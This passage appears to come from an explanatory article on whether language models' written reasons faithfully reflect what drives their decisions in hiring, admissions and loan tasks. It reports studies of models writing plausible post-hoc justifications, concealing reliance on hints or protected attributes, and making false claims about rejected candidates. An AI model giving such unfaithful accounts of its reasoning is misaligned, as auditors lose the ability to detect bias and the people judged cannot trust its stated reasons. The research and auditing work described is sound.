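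Results also vary across models and tests. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender in its hiring task. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a company description was enough to create a gap, so an employer can't assume that a result from someone else's prompt applies to its own.

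### When written reasons help

Stated reasons do contain real information about models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict how a model would answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, on balance:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

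If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be one third, which is roughly what the best models achieved. Explanations from every model in the study helped. Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a hint had changed the answer, and got gains of −0.08 and −0.19, although the first could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because an explanation can be a good guide to a model's usual behaviour and still mislead when something hidden decided the answer. Those are the cases an auditor of bias cares about.

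Reasons can also directly expose the use of a protected attribute. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. For one fact related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions, it wrote that an applicant's background "adds diversity value", so a university would know what to investigate. But in loan decisions, it called such facts irrelevant. These statements also count as mentions, so a high rate of mentions doesn't mean that a model's stated reasons reveal what influenced it.

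A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening doesn't require such reasoning, because a model can easily decide first and then write a plausible justification. On harder tasks, written reasoning may also be becoming less reliable, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

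Training might make stated reasons more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research in which models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but still disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned influences in QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, as in a related model that was not.

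Luo and colleagues change the answer to fit the explanation instead. A second language model deletes every fact that the first explanation didn't cite as a reason, and the original model then answers again without seeing its first response. In the nursing example, this would remove the candidates' genders. On the questions with hints, the correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often explanations mentioned it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. The method works only if the second model identifies everything that needs deleting. If the explanation cited a candidate's links to Morehouse as a strength, the college would stay in the résumé and could still signal race.

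People can also check reasons given in words against the record. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose among encyclopedia entries and say what a rejected entry lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the entry did contain the fact. A job applicant could spot that kind of mistake without access to the model, but correcting it might not change the decision. In one set of tests, the models switched to a rejected entry more often after Rastogi added a fact it really lacked than after an irrelevant addition, but two other sets did not clearly confirm the effect.
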